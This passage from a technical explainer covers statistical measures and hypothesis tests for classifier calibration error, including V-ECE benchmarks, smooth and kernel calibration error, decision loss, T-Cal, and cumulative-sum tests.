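The fitted curve also varies from sample to sample. The table shows average results, computed with a normal approximation, when the curve's value at each score is the observed frequency among 50 cases. The calibrated model gives the same two scores, but both match the true frequencies.

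| | True value | Plug-in | Held-out loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, miscalibrated model | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| Squared, miscalibrated model | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0084 |
| L1, calibrated model | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Squared, calibrated model | 0 | 0.0033 | −0.0033 |

For the miscalibrated model's L1 error, the plug-in estimate is slightly closer to the truth than the held-out estimate. But for a model with no calibration error, the plug-in estimate is 0.045, while the held-out estimate averages zero. For the miscalibrated model, the held-out estimate is a third too low for squared error but only an eighth too low for L1 error. The L1 shortfall is smaller because mistakes about the sign of the gap are likely only where the gap is small, so they have little effect on the estimate.

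The signs also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In this example, the score of 0.6 is too low and contributes 0.025, and the score of 0.9 is too high and contributes 0.075. Berta and colleagues estimate the two parts separately with the same procedure.

### How V-ECE performed on models with known errors

Berta and colleagues call this estimator V-ECE. By default, it first applies temperature scaling and then corrects the result with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. They tested it on models that classify tabular data. They applied each of eight types of model, including two neural networks, to 22 datasets with two classes and 21 with between 3 and 26 classes. This gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases.

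Berta and colleagues constructed the true error in four steps:

1. For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2, a large pretrained model for tabular data, to at least 8,000 separate cases. It learned to predict the real labels from the classifier's scores.
2. They declared the resulting function to be the true η.
3. They discarded the real test labels and drew new ones at random from this η, three times for each classifier.
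4. They computed the true error directly from η and the test scores, and gave the estimators only the scores and the new labels.

The median true L1 error was 0.012 for the binary classifiers. For the multiclass ones it was 0.057, added up over all classes.

The comparison on binary classifiers covered 17 estimators. Some were plug-in estimates that used bins, isotonic regression or a kernel, along with the debiased ECE and smooth ECE. Others measured the loss reduction on the same cases they used for fitting, as CORP does. The rest were versions of V-ECE with different curves, such as beta calibration, which has three parameters. Only five estimators could handle more than two classes.

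The paper's main text and detailed tables disagree on several figures, and the numbers below come from the tables. "Median share" is the median of the estimate divided by the true error, so 1 is ideal. "Too high" is the share of test sets on which the estimate exceeded the true error.

| Binary classifiers | L1: median share | L1: too high | Squared: median share | Squared: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
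| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 0.48 | 16% |
| V-ECE with beta calibration | 0.84 | 24% | 0.48 | 16% |
| V-ECE with 15 equal-mass bins | 0.48 | 6% | 0.00 | 1% |
| Debiased ECE | – | – | 0.97 | 45% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 1.39 | 66% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Isotonic plug-in | 1.40 | 93% | 2.12 | 95% |
| Isotonic loss reduction, same cases (CORP) | 1.97 | 98% | 4.31 | 99% |
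| Kernel plug-in | 2.20 | 97% | 7.05 | 98% |

The errors were in the direction the theory predicts. The usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high on 88% of test sets, and V-ECE was too high on 27%. V-ECE's advantage in accuracy is smaller. Its absolute errors on the L1 version totaled 22% of the total true error, compared with 28% for ECE with equal-mass bins. According to the detailed tables, that lead is statistically significant, while V-ECE and the debiased ECE are tied on the squared error. The main text reports the opposite on both points, so neither lead over the bins is certain. Beta calibration did at least as well as gradient boosting on the L1 error and took about 3 milliseconds per 1,000 cases instead of 1.6 seconds.

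With more than two classes, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate estimator:

| Multiclass classifiers | L1: median share | L1: too high | Squared: median share | Squared: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.70 | 2% | 0.34 | 0% |
| V-ECE with matrix scaling | 0.64 | 2% | 0.25 | 2% |
| V-ECE with temperature scaling | 0.63 | 2% | 0.12 | 1% |
| V-ECE with a kernel | 0.46 | 1% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Kernel plug-in | 2.31 | 98% | 7.58 | 98% |

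The main text reports overestimates of 5 to 10% for V-ECE here, instead of 0 to 2%. The two kernel rows use the same type of curve, but averaging its distance from the scores typically gives more than twice the true L1 error, while measuring the loss it removes gives less than half the true value. The quality of the curve therefore still matters a great deal for full-vector calibration.

The squared errors were much harder to recover in both settings. The main text gives lower median recovered shares than the tables, 0.37 for binary and 0.30 for multiclass classifiers. Low recovery is almost unavoidable when the errors are small. If a model is off by 0.012 at every score and the fitted curve is off by 0.010, the estimate misses (0.010/0.012)², or about 70%, of the squared error. The L1 estimate misses nothing as long as the curve is on the correct side of the scores.

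Of the 528 binary test sets, 83 gave a negative L1 estimate and 189 gave a negative squared estimate. Berta and colleagues replaced these with zero, which always brings a negative estimate closer to the true error. However, the average estimate can then slightly exceed the true error when a model is nearly calibrated.

An estimator that usually overestimates calibration error can still rank models correctly, because the order doesn't change if all the estimates are too high by a similar amount. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each binary dataset by estimated L1 error and compared the order with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.79 for both the ECE with equal-width bins and the isotonic plug-in, and 0.66 for V-ECE. This fits the CIFAR-5m results, where isotonic regression also ranked best. On the multiclass datasets, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of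 0.89 against 0.73 for the kernel plug-in.

The benchmark depends on calibration functions fitted by TabICLv2. Berta and colleagues warn that noise in the fit may make the constructed η rougher than the real one, and so harder to recover. They also warn that other kinds of models and data may be miscalibrated in different ways. Many of the binary classifiers were close to calibrated, where every estimator is least accurate. None of the 344 classifiers worked on images or text, so the median shares of 0.84 and 0.70 can't be used to correct a language model's V-ECE.

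## Is there a measure of miscalibration that finite data can estimate without assumptions?

A tester can estimate several measures of miscalibration from a test set without assuming anything about η, but the true calibration error isn't one of them. These measures are zero for a calibrated model and close to zero if a very small change to the scores would make the model calibrated. The true calibration error can be large in that second case.

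### A tiny change in the scores can create a large error

A small change in a model's scores can cause a large change in its true calibration error. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are equally likely, and the label is always 0 for a and always 1 for b. A model that gives both a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases with that score have label 1. If the scores change to 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, the true frequency of label 1 is 0 at the lower score and 1 at the higher one. The gap between score and frequency is then 0.499 for both inputs, so the true calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. With scores of 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, the error is 0.5 − ε, so a smaller nonzero change produces a larger error.

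The binned error here depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. With an odd number, both scores fall in the middle bin, where their gaps cancel and the binned error is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the scores, and the binned error is almost 0.5.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use this example to argue for a different standard. They expect a network that gives nearly every input its own score to be in a similar position, with a true calibration error that greatly overstates how far the model is from being calibrated. Their alternative is the distance to calibration,

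min E|f(X) − g(X)|,

where the minimum is over all models g that are perfectly calibrated on the same inputs.

Only two models are calibrated on inputs a and b. A calibrated model that gives both inputs the same score must give 0.5, and one that gives them different scores must give 0 to a and 1 to b. The model that gives 0.5 − ε to a and 0.5 + ε to b is ε away from the first and 0.5 − ε away from the second. Its distance to calibration is the smaller of these, which is 0.001 when ε = 0.001.

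The true calibration error is also the distance to the calibrated model that replaces every score s with η(s). It is therefore never smaller than the distance to calibration. It is larger when giving cases with different scores one shared score changes the scores less than correcting each score separately.

Changing a model's scores by d on average changes its distance to calibration by at most d. Błasiok and colleagues show that this distance is the largest measure that has this property and is zero for every calibrated model.

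### Scores and labels don't determine the distance

The definition of the distance involves the inputs, because g can give different scores to two inputs that share a score under f. A test set of scores and labels doesn't show whether such a split is possible. Gopalan and Hu give an example, shown here with specific numbers:

| Input | Share of cases | True frequency | Model's score | Score in a calibrated model nearby |
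|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The outcome happens in half of the cases with a score of 0.375 and in half of those with a score of 0.625, so the true calibration error is 0.125. Moving the scores of inputs 2 and 3 to 0.5 is enough to make the model calibrated. These inputs make up a fifth of the cases and their scores move by 0.125, so the distance to calibration is 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025.

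Now suppose that every label is a fair coin toss, and the model gives 0.375 to half of the inputs and 0.625 to the rest. The scores and labels have the same distribution as before, but every calibrated model now has to give 0.5 to every input, so the distance is 0.125. The ratio between the two distances grows as the errors shrink. For example, if the scores are 0.49 and 0.51, the distances are about 0.0002 and 0.01.

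Błasiok and colleagues therefore define two further distances that depend only on scores and labels. The lower distance is the smallest distance to calibration in any population that would produce the same scores and labels, and the upper distance is the largest. Equivalently, the upper distance is the smallest average change in scores that makes the model calibrated if cases with the same score must still share a score afterward.

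The upper distance is provably at most four times the square root of the lower distance. The example shows that the gap can be quadratic, so no measure based on scores and labels can estimate the true distance more precisely than that, even with unlimited data.

The upper distance doesn't depend on the inputs, but it is still hard to estimate. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that estimating it to better than a quadratic factor can take a number of cases that grows at least like √k, where k is the number of different scores. If nearly all of a network's scores are different, the number of cases needed has no useful limit. The lower distance, however, can be estimated well from finite data.

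### Smooth calibration error

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced smooth calibration error in 2008 under the name "weak calibration". It is the largest value of

E[w(S)(Y − S)]

over weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1, so that |w(s) − w(t)| ≤ |s − t| for any two scores.

For a calibrated model, Y − S averages zero at every score, so the result is zero whatever the weights. For a model that is too high by 0.1 everywhere, a constant weight of −1 gives 0.1. For inputs a and b, the average is

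0.5 · (0.5 − ε) · [w(0.5 + ε) − w(0.5 − ε)].

The scores are 2ε apart, so the bracket can't exceed 2ε. The smooth calibration error is therefore ε(0.5 − ε), or about 0.0005 when ε = 0.001.

Without the limit on the slope, the best weight would be +1 wherever η(s) is above s and −1 wherever it is below, and the average would be the true calibration error. V-ECE has to estimate these signs. Smooth calibration error can be estimated without finding the signs at individual scores, because its weights can't switch rapidly between +1 and −1.

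This restriction is also why a finite sample is enough. If every score in a test set is different, unrestricted weights could be +1 for every case with label 1 and −1 for every case with label 0. The average would then be the mean of |y − s|, which is about 1/3 for a calibrated model with uniformly distributed scores, however large the sample. With a slope of at most 1, two cases whose scores differ by 0.001 have weights that differ by at most 0.001, so the weights can't fit individual labels and most of the noise averages out.

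Błasiok and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to get within ε of the smooth calibration error, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

log(1/δ) / ε².

Quadrupling the number of cases halves the error of the estimate. The constant doesn't depend on the model or on η, so this guarantee holds even in world B, where the smooth calibration error is close to zero, as in world A.

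To compute the estimate, a tester treats the weights at the n observed scores as unknowns z₁, …, z_n and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

1. Maximise the average of z_i(y_i − s_i).
2. Keep every z_i between −1 and 1.
3. Keep |z_i − z_j| ≤ |s_i − s_j| for every pair of cases.

Once the scores are sorted, the last condition needs to be imposed only on neighbouring cases, so the number of constraints grows linearly with n.

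The estimate still has a noise floor. Setting every weight to 0 gives an average of 0, so the maximum can't be negative, and noise raises it above 0 on average even for a calibrated model. With uniform scores and 1,000 cases, that floor is between 0.010 and 0.017 by a normal approximation, compared with 0.038 for the binned ECE with 15 bins in the same setting. The estimate also doesn't require choosing a number of bins.

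A low floor is less impressive if the measure itself is also lower, and it often is. The three-score model in the first section has a true calibration error of 0.09, because its score of 0.2 is too low by 0.1 and its score of 0.9 is too high by 0.2. The best weights are 1 at the score of 0.2 and 0.3 at the score of 0.9, which gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.038.

The slope limit prevents the weight from reaching −1 at 0.9, so part of the miscalibration cancels. Smooth calibration error and binned ECE are therefore on different scales, and a smooth calibration error of 0.04 does not indicate better calibration than a binned ECE of 0.09.

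### How smooth calibration error relates to the distance

Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. The upper bound has a short proof. Suppose that moving the scores by d on average makes the model calibrated. The factors w(S) and Y − S are both at most 1 in absolute value, and neither changes faster than the score, so the move changes the average of their product by at most 2d. That average is zero once the model is calibrated, so it was at most 2d originally.

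The other direction is harder, and Błasiok and colleagues prove it with linear programming duality. Gopalan and colleagues give a shorter proof. They treat the joint distribution of scores and labels as probability mass that can be moved, where the distance moved is the change in score, plus 1 if the label changes too. The lower distance equals the minimum average distance the mass must move to make the distribution calibrated.

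These results give a range for the true distance to calibration. If the smooth calibration error is 0.01, the distance is at least 0.005 and at most 4 × √0.02, or about 0.57. The upper end covers the worst case. Most models are probably far below it, but scores and labels alone aren't enough to confirm that.

All of this concerns yes-or-no outcomes, including whether a top prediction is correct. According to Gopalan and Hu, smooth calibration error does not extend to more than two classes.

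### Interval calibration error

People who want to keep using bins can get an upper bound on the distance by adding the bin width. Suppose someone replaces every score in a bin with the true frequency in that bin. The new model is calibrated. Each score has moved by at most the width of its bin plus the gap between the bin's mean score and its frequency. Averaging over the bins gives

upper distance ≤ binned error + average bin width,

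with each width weighted by the share of cases in the bin. A model with a binned error of 0.02 in 15 equal-width bins is thus at most 0.02 + 0.067 = 0.087 from calibration. This applies to the binned error for the whole population, so an estimate from a test set also needs an allowance for noise.

Interval calibration error is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all ways of dividing the scores into intervals. Wider bins let opposite gaps cancel, but they increase the width term. For inputs a and b, the best choice is a single bin from 0.499 to 0.501, which has no binned error and a width of 0.002.

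Searching over every possible set of bins is impractical, so Błasiok and colleagues propose a version that is easier to estimate. It uses equal bins and tries widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each width, it averages the binned error over many random shifts of the bin boundaries and adds the width, then it takes the smallest total across widths. The random shifts keep the result from depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. With bins of width 0.1, a boundary falls between 0.499 and 0.501 for only 2% of shifts, so the average binned error is about 0.01 instead of 0 or 0.499.

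Their guarantee for this version requires a number of cases proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the error ε takes eight times as many cases instead of four. But unlike smooth calibration error, the result is an upper bound on the distance.

### Kernel calibration error

Kernel calibration error replaces the optimisation over weights with a formula. Its square, for n cases, is

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (y_i − s_i)(y_j − s_j) K(s_i, s_j),

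where the kernel K is larger for scores that are closer together. If neighbouring cases tend to miss in the same direction, their products are positive and the sum is large. If the misses are independent noise, positive and negative products roughly cancel, although the terms with i = j always add something.

Aviral Kumar, Sunita Sarawagi and Ujjwal Jain proposed the yes-or-no version in 2018 as a penalty to use during training. In 2019 Widmann and colleagues extended it to full-vector calibration. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) describes an unbiased estimator of the squared error from that work. The estimator splits the test set into separate pairs of cases, computes one product for each pair, and averages the products. Like the pair method for debiasing bins, it never multiplies a case by itself,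 so it averages zero for a calibrated model. In the paper's experiments, this estimator was noisier than the alternatives.

The choice of kernel matters more than it might seem. Błasiok and colleagues compare the Laplace kernel, exp(−|s − t|), with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(s − t)²). Kernel calibration error is also the largest value of E[w(S)(Y − S)] over a set of weight functions, and the kernel determines the set:

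- The Laplace kernel limits the total of the squared weights and squared slopes. Up to a factor of 3, this allows every weight function that smooth calibration error uses. The Laplace error is therefore at least a third of the smooth calibration error. It is also at most a constant times the square root of the lower distance.
- The Gaussian kernel penalises rapid changes far more heavily. If the miscalibration is a mixture of waves, a wave of frequency ω has a weight proportional to exp(−ω²/4) in the squared error, compared with 1/(1 + ω²) for the Laplace kernel. At ω = 10, a wave that repeats every 0.63, these weights are about 10⁻¹¹ and 0.01.

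With the Gaussian kernel, a model's kernel calibration error can be practically zero even when its smooth calibration error is substantial. Błasiok and colleagues construct models for which, as ε approaches 0, the smooth error shrinks only like a power of ε while the Gaussian kernel error shrinks like exp(−1/ε).

The double sum has n² terms, or 100 million for 10,000 cases. Błasiok and colleagues suggest averaging 10n terms chosen at random, which estimates the squared error to within roughly 1/√n. Taking the square root magnifies that uncertainty when the error is small.

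### SmoothECE

Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to look more like the familiar ECE. It replaces the bins with a Gaussian curve of width σ around each score, adds up the differences y − s under these curves, and only then takes absolute values:

∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, s_i)(y_i − s_i)| dt.

Curves near 0 or 1 are reflected at the boundary, so no weight falls outside the possible scores. A larger σ lets differences of opposite sign cancel over a longer range, which lowers the result.

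The method automatically sets σ to the width at which SmoothECE equals σ. If SmoothECE is 0.03, for example, the Gaussian curves also had a width of 0.03. A narrower curve would give an error larger than its width, and a wider curve would give an error smaller than its width. The Gaussian kernel doesn't cause the problem described above because its width shrinks along with the error.

Automatic smoothing doesn't remove the noise floor. For a calibrated model with uniform scores, a normal approximation gives an average estimate of about 0.30/n^(1/3), which is 0.030 for 1,000 cases and 0.014 for 10,000. The corresponding averages for the ECE with 15 bins are 0.038 and 0.012.

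The table compares the measures, with unlimited data, for the two inputs at the start of this section:

| Measure | Both scores 0.5 | Scores 0.499 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0 | 0.499 |
| Binned error, 10 bins | 0 | 0.499 |
| Binned error, 15 bins | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to calibration | 0 | 0.001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Interval calibration error | 0 | 0.002 |
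| Kernel calibration error, Laplace | 0 | 0.016 |
| SmoothECE | 0 | 0.020 |

The last two values are larger because they shrink like √ε in this example, while the three above them shrink like ε. All five approach zero as the scores approach 0.5, but a SmoothECE of 0.02 and a smooth calibration error of 0.02 can come from very different models. Finite data can also estimate the averaged two-bin error, which splits the scores at a random point.

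### A small smooth error can hide a large avoidable loss

The example with inputs a and b makes the true calibration error look unreasonable. Gopalan and colleagues use almost the same example against smooth calibration error. Suppose someone acts whenever the score is at least 0.5, and loses 1 for acting on a or failing to act on b. Compare two models:

- The good model gives 0.499 to a and 0.501 to b. The decision is always right, and the average loss is 0.
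- The bad model gives 0.501 to a and 0.499 to b. The decision is always wrong, and the average loss is 1.

Both models have a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005, but anyone who knew how the bad model behaved could avoid the entire loss by reversing the decisions they would otherwise base on its scores.

The true calibration error doesn't separate these models either, since it is 0.499 for the good one and 0.501 for the bad one. But it does indicate that trusting the scores could lead to bad decisions, which is true even for the good model. Someone who acts only when the score is at least 0.51 would never act on b, although b always has label 1.

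Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu turned this kind of loss into a measure in 2024. Their calibration decision loss compares the payoff from trusting the scores with the best payoff that anyone could get by reinterpreting them. It takes the largest difference over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that

squared calibration error ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × L1 calibration error.

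A small true calibration error therefore limits every decision maker's loss, but the actual loss can be much smaller than the upper bound. Consider two models that both have a true calibration error of 0.05 and a smooth calibration error of 0.05. The first always gives 0.5 when the true frequency is 0.55. Someone who earns one point for a correct guess would be right 55% of the time by guessing 1, but only 45% of the time if they break the tie at 0.5 by guessing 0, an average loss of 0.10 points. The second model's scores are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. Its calibration decision loss is at most 0.0026, because for any given threshold only about 5% of cases have a score on one side and a true frequency on the other, and the choice makes little difference in those cases.

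### Adding noise restores a guarantee

Gopalan and colleagues show that smooth calibration error does limit the avoidable loss if someone adds random noise to the scores before using them. The noise is uniform between −σ and σ, and any result below 0 or above 1 is moved to the nearest limit. For losses between −1 and 1, the loss that anyone could avoid by reinterpreting the noisy scores is at most a constant times

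σ + (smooth calibration error)/σ.

The second term comes from the effect of noise on decisions. A threshold rule switches abruptly between actions, but with noise the chance of acting changes gradually with the original score, at a rate of at most about 1/σ. Dividing this chance by a number of that size gives one of the weight functions used in defining smooth calibration error. The first term is the loss from shifting every score by up to σ. The best choice of σ is about the square root of the smooth calibration error, which makes the bound proportional to that square root. Gopalan and colleagues also construct an example in which the avoidable loss is this large, up to a constant.

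With σ = 0.02, the bad model's average loss falls from 1 to 0.525. The best use of its noisy scores would give a loss of 0.475, so the avoidable loss is 0.05. But the same noise raises the good model's loss from 0 to 0.475. Adding noise protects people from misleading digits, but it also destroys the information in useful ones. The guarantee also holds only relative to other uses of the noisy scores. Gopalan and colleagues show that it fails if the comparison is with the best use of the original scores.

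They also prove that the noisy scores do nearly as well as any calibrated model whose scores are close to the original ones. In this example, the nearby calibrated model gives 0.5 to both inputs and has a loss of 0.5.

### Why decision loss is hard to estimate

Calibration decision loss has the same two problems as the true calibration error. It jumps when the scores change slightly. For inputs a and b, it is 0 when both scores are 0.5 but at least 0.249 when they are 0.499 and 0.501. It is also impossible to estimate in general, because a test set can't distinguish world A, where the loss is 0, from world B, where it is at least the squared calibration error, 1/6.

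The difficulty comes from comparing the scores with every possible reinterpretation of them. In world B, the best rule is to act in some cells and not in others, and nobody can learn which without data from each cell.

This also weakens the case for calibration decision loss as a practical standard. Only someone who already knows η can avoid the loss in world B. A person with 10,000 cases and 10 billion cells couldn't avoid it, so a measure that leaves it out may describe their situation better. Supporters of smooth calibration error can also argue that few sensible decisions should depend on the third decimal place of a network's score.

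The bad model, by contrast, repeats its two scores, so twenty labelled cases would be enough to show that its answers are backwards. Smooth calibration error discards that evidence. When a model gives only a few different scores, the true calibration error is easy to estimate, and I see little reason to replace it with a measure that allows the scores to move.

There is also a compromise between the two approaches. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* proposes cutoff calibration error, the largest value of

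|E[(Y − S) · 1(S is in I)]|

over all intervals I, where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Finite data can estimate it because an interval has only two endpoints, which leaves little room to fit noise. One can compute it from the running total of label minus score, which also forms the basis of some tests for miscalibration. Gopalan and Hu explain that it limits the avoidable loss relative to rules that never reverse the order of the scores. That covers someone who moves a threshold, but not someone who picks out thousands of separate cells.

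Cutoff calibration error is about 0.25 for both the good and the bad model, so it gives the warning that smooth calibration error doesn't. But it jumps from 0 to 0.25 when the scores move from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501, so a difference in rounding could change the result.

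## How can real miscalibration be told from sampling noise?

The earlier worked example with 200 cases and five bins had a binned ECE of 0.074, while a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would average about 0.05. The ECE alone isn't enough to rule out chance because, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out, it measures the size of an error but not its statistical significance. Assessing significance takes a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated. The tester rejects this hypothesis if a calibrated model would rarely produce a result this extreme.

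### Drawing new labels from the model's own scores

If a model is calibrated, a case with score s has label 1 with probability s. A computer can therefore simulate as many test sets from a calibrated model as the tester wants. Bröcker and Smith used this idea in 2007 to put error bars on reliability diagrams, under the name consistency resampling, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues later used it to test calibration. One version goes as follows:

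1. Choose a statistic, such as the binned ECE with five equal-width bins, before looking at any results.
2. Compute it on the real test set and call the result t.
3. Keep all the scores but discard the labels. For each score s, generate a random number between 0 and 1, and set the new label to 1 if the number is below s and to 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the statistic from the scores and the new labels.
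5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 3,000.
6. Count the simulated values that are at least t, add 1, and divide by the number of simulations plus 1. This is the p-value.
7. Reject calibration if the p-value is at most 0.05.

For the 200 cases, a normal approximation gives simulated ECEs with a mean of 0.049 and a standard deviation of 0.017. About 8% of them would be at least as high as the observed 0.074, so the p-value is about 0.08 and the tester doesn't reject the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. An ECE of about 0.079 would have been high enough to reject it.

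Other versions also resample the scores. The advantage of keeping them fixed is that the real labels come from exactly the same distribution as the simulated ones if the model is calibrated and the cases are independent. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5% for any sample size, without any assumption about smoothness. This guarantee fails if someone has recalibrated the model on the test set, or if the cases are related, as pixels from one photograph or rewordings of one question are.

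The procedure works with any estimator of calibration error, as Jürgens and colleagues note, but the choice can change the result. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, developed for logistic regression, divides each bin's squared gap by the variance expected from chance and adds up the results. The total for the 200 cases is 11.5, just above the usual 5% threshold of 11.1 for five bins on new data, so this test rejects calibration. It gives more weight to the bin from 0.8 to 1, where a calibrated model's labels vary little. A tester who tried both statistics and reported the smaller p-value would have a false-alarm rate above 5%.

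### What the result of a test means

A rejection is evidence that the calibration error isn't zero, but the error may still be tiny. Suppose a model's scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and are all too high by 0.01. With 100,000 cases, a standard test would almost certainly reject calibration, although few users would care about an error that small. Lee and colleagues don't expect any model trained on finite data to be perfectly calibrated.

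A test can fail to reject calibration just because the test set was too small. In simulations from *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a likelihood-ratio test reliably detected a large miscalibration with more than 10,000 cases, but detected a small one only about 60% of the time even with 50,000. At any given sample size, tests miss miscalibration that oscillates fast enough, as the impossibility proofs showed. If a model passes, Lee and colleagues suggest using it as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. Showing that its calibration error is small requires an upper bound on that error.

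### T-Cal

Lee and colleagues designed T-Cal to detect the smallest possible errors when the calibration function is smooth. Its statistic is a debiased version of the squared binned error. Debiasing matters even though resampling already accounts for the noise floor, because miscalibration can change the amount of noise. For example, if a bin has a single case with a score of 0.6 and the model is calibrated, the squared gap averages 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the true frequency is 0.7, it averages 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.22. The miscalibrated model gets the lower value because its labels are less variable. Lee and colleagues prove this can also happen with many cases if the bins are fine enough.

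T-Cal chooses the number of bins from the smoothness of the calibration function. For a yes-or-no outcome, n test cases and Hölder exponent a, it uses

n^(2/(4a + 1))

bins, rounded down. With 10,000 cases, that is 464 bins for a = 0.5, 39 for a = 1 and 7 for a = 2. A smoother function needs fewer bins because it can't change much within each one.

Nobody knows the smoothness a for a real network, so the adaptive version runs the test with 2, 4, 8, 16 and further powers of two as the number of bins, and rejects calibration if any of these tests does. Each test gets an equal share of the 5% false-alarm rate. With 8,000 cases there are 23 tests, so each may raise a false alarm only about 0.2% of the time. In theory, not knowing the smoothness raises the smallest detectable error only by a logarithmic factor.

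In simulations with rapidly oscillating calibration functions, T-Cal missed far fewer miscalibrated models than two older tests. One used the ordinary L1 binned ECE with a fixed number of bins, and the other fitted a logistic curve to the labels and checked whether its intercept and slope differed from those of a calibrated model. Neither improved with more data, because the oscillations cancelled within the fixed bins and a logistic curve can't oscillate. The comparison favours T-Cal because it had the correct smoothness for choosing its bins. Fitting a logistic curve is a sensible way to detect plain overconfidence.

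Lee and colleagues also tested nine image classifiers, three each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested top-label calibration for the original scores and after five recalibration methods. All nine original models failed. Of the 45 recalibrated versions, 12 passed. A lower ECE with 15 equal-width bins didn't always mean a better result:

| Network and dataset | Recalibration | Binned ECE | Calibration rejected? |
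|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 56, CIFAR-100 | Platt scaling | 1.84% | No |
| ResNet 56, CIFAR-100 | Scaling-binning | 1.57% | Yes |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | Isotonic regression | 1.76% | No |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-100 | Polynomial scaling | 1.69% | Yes |
| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | Polynomial scaling | 0.62% | No |
| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | Isotonic regression | 0.63% | Yes |
| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | Histogram binning | 0.46% | Yes |

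The recalibrated CIFAR-100 versions had 8,000 test images each. With 15 bins and uniform scores, a calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 1.4%, so noise could account for much of the CIFAR-100 figures. The ResNet 56 reversal may also come from using different tests for the two versions. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid curve and gives continuous scores, which Lee and colleagues tested with adaptive T-Cal. Scaling-binning gives only 15 different scores, so they used a test based on the binomial distribution. The MobileNet-v2 reversal is cleaner evidence because both versions were tested with T-Cal.

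The exact false-alarm rate in these experiments is unclear. For each number of bins, Lee and colleagues report setting the threshold at the upper 5% quantile of 3,000 simulated values. If they didn't divide the 5% among the bin counts, a calibrated model would fail more than 5% of the time.

### Adding up the differences instead of binning them

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, recommend statistics that need no bins. They sort the cases by score and plot the running total of label minus score, divided by n, against the share of cases processed so far. The slope over any stretch of the plot is the average of label minus score there, so the line is roughly flat where the model is calibrated, slopes down where it is overconfident, and slopes up where it is underconfident.

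Two numbers summarise the plot. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest distance of the running total from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the highest point minus the lowest, counting the starting point of zero. To judge significance, one divides either by

σ = √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i)) / n,

the standard deviation of the final total for a calibrated model. In large samples, a calibrated model then averages about 1.25 on the first statistic and 1.60 on the second. The 5% thresholds are about 2.24 and 2.50.

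In the 200-case example, the running total (before dividing by n) is 1, 4, 4, −2 and −6.8 at the ends of the five bins. Its largest distance from zero is 6.8 and its range is 10.8. Dividing these by the standard deviation of 5.66 gives 1.20 and 1.91, so neither is significant. The exact values could be a little higher, since the running total may peak inside a bin.

These statistics can detect any fixed miscalibration given enough data, and they have no settings to adjust. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show in simulations that the statistics separate calibrated from miscalibrated models as the sample grows, while the average binned ECE with 16 cases per bin stays nearly the same for both. However, the ECE is hard to estimate well with bins this small.

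Cumulative tests avoid bins, but they can miss some errors that a binned test would find. Suppose 1,000 cases have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, which makes σ about 0.015. If every score is too high by 0.05, the running total drifts down by 0.05, or 3.4σ, and the cumulative test will usually detect it. But suppose the scores are alternately too low and too high by 0.1 in six equal bands. Each band moves the total by only 0.017, or 1.1σ, before the next band cancels it, which is less than the range noise alone produces. A debiased test with six matching bins would find this pattern easily, since its statistic would average about 13 times its standard deviation under calibration. The cumulative test would need roughly 10,000 cases to find it.

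The values are also harder to interpret than an ECE. Before division by σ, the Kuiper statistic is the largest net miscalibration over any range of scores, measured as a share of all cases, which makes it the test-set version of the cutoff calibration error in the last section. A value of 0.02 could mean that every score is off by 0.02 or a tenth of the scores are off by 0.2. After division by σ, the value grows with the sample size for a miscalibrated model, so it measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not the size of the error. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues rely on the plot for the missing detail and argue that its slopes are easy to read.

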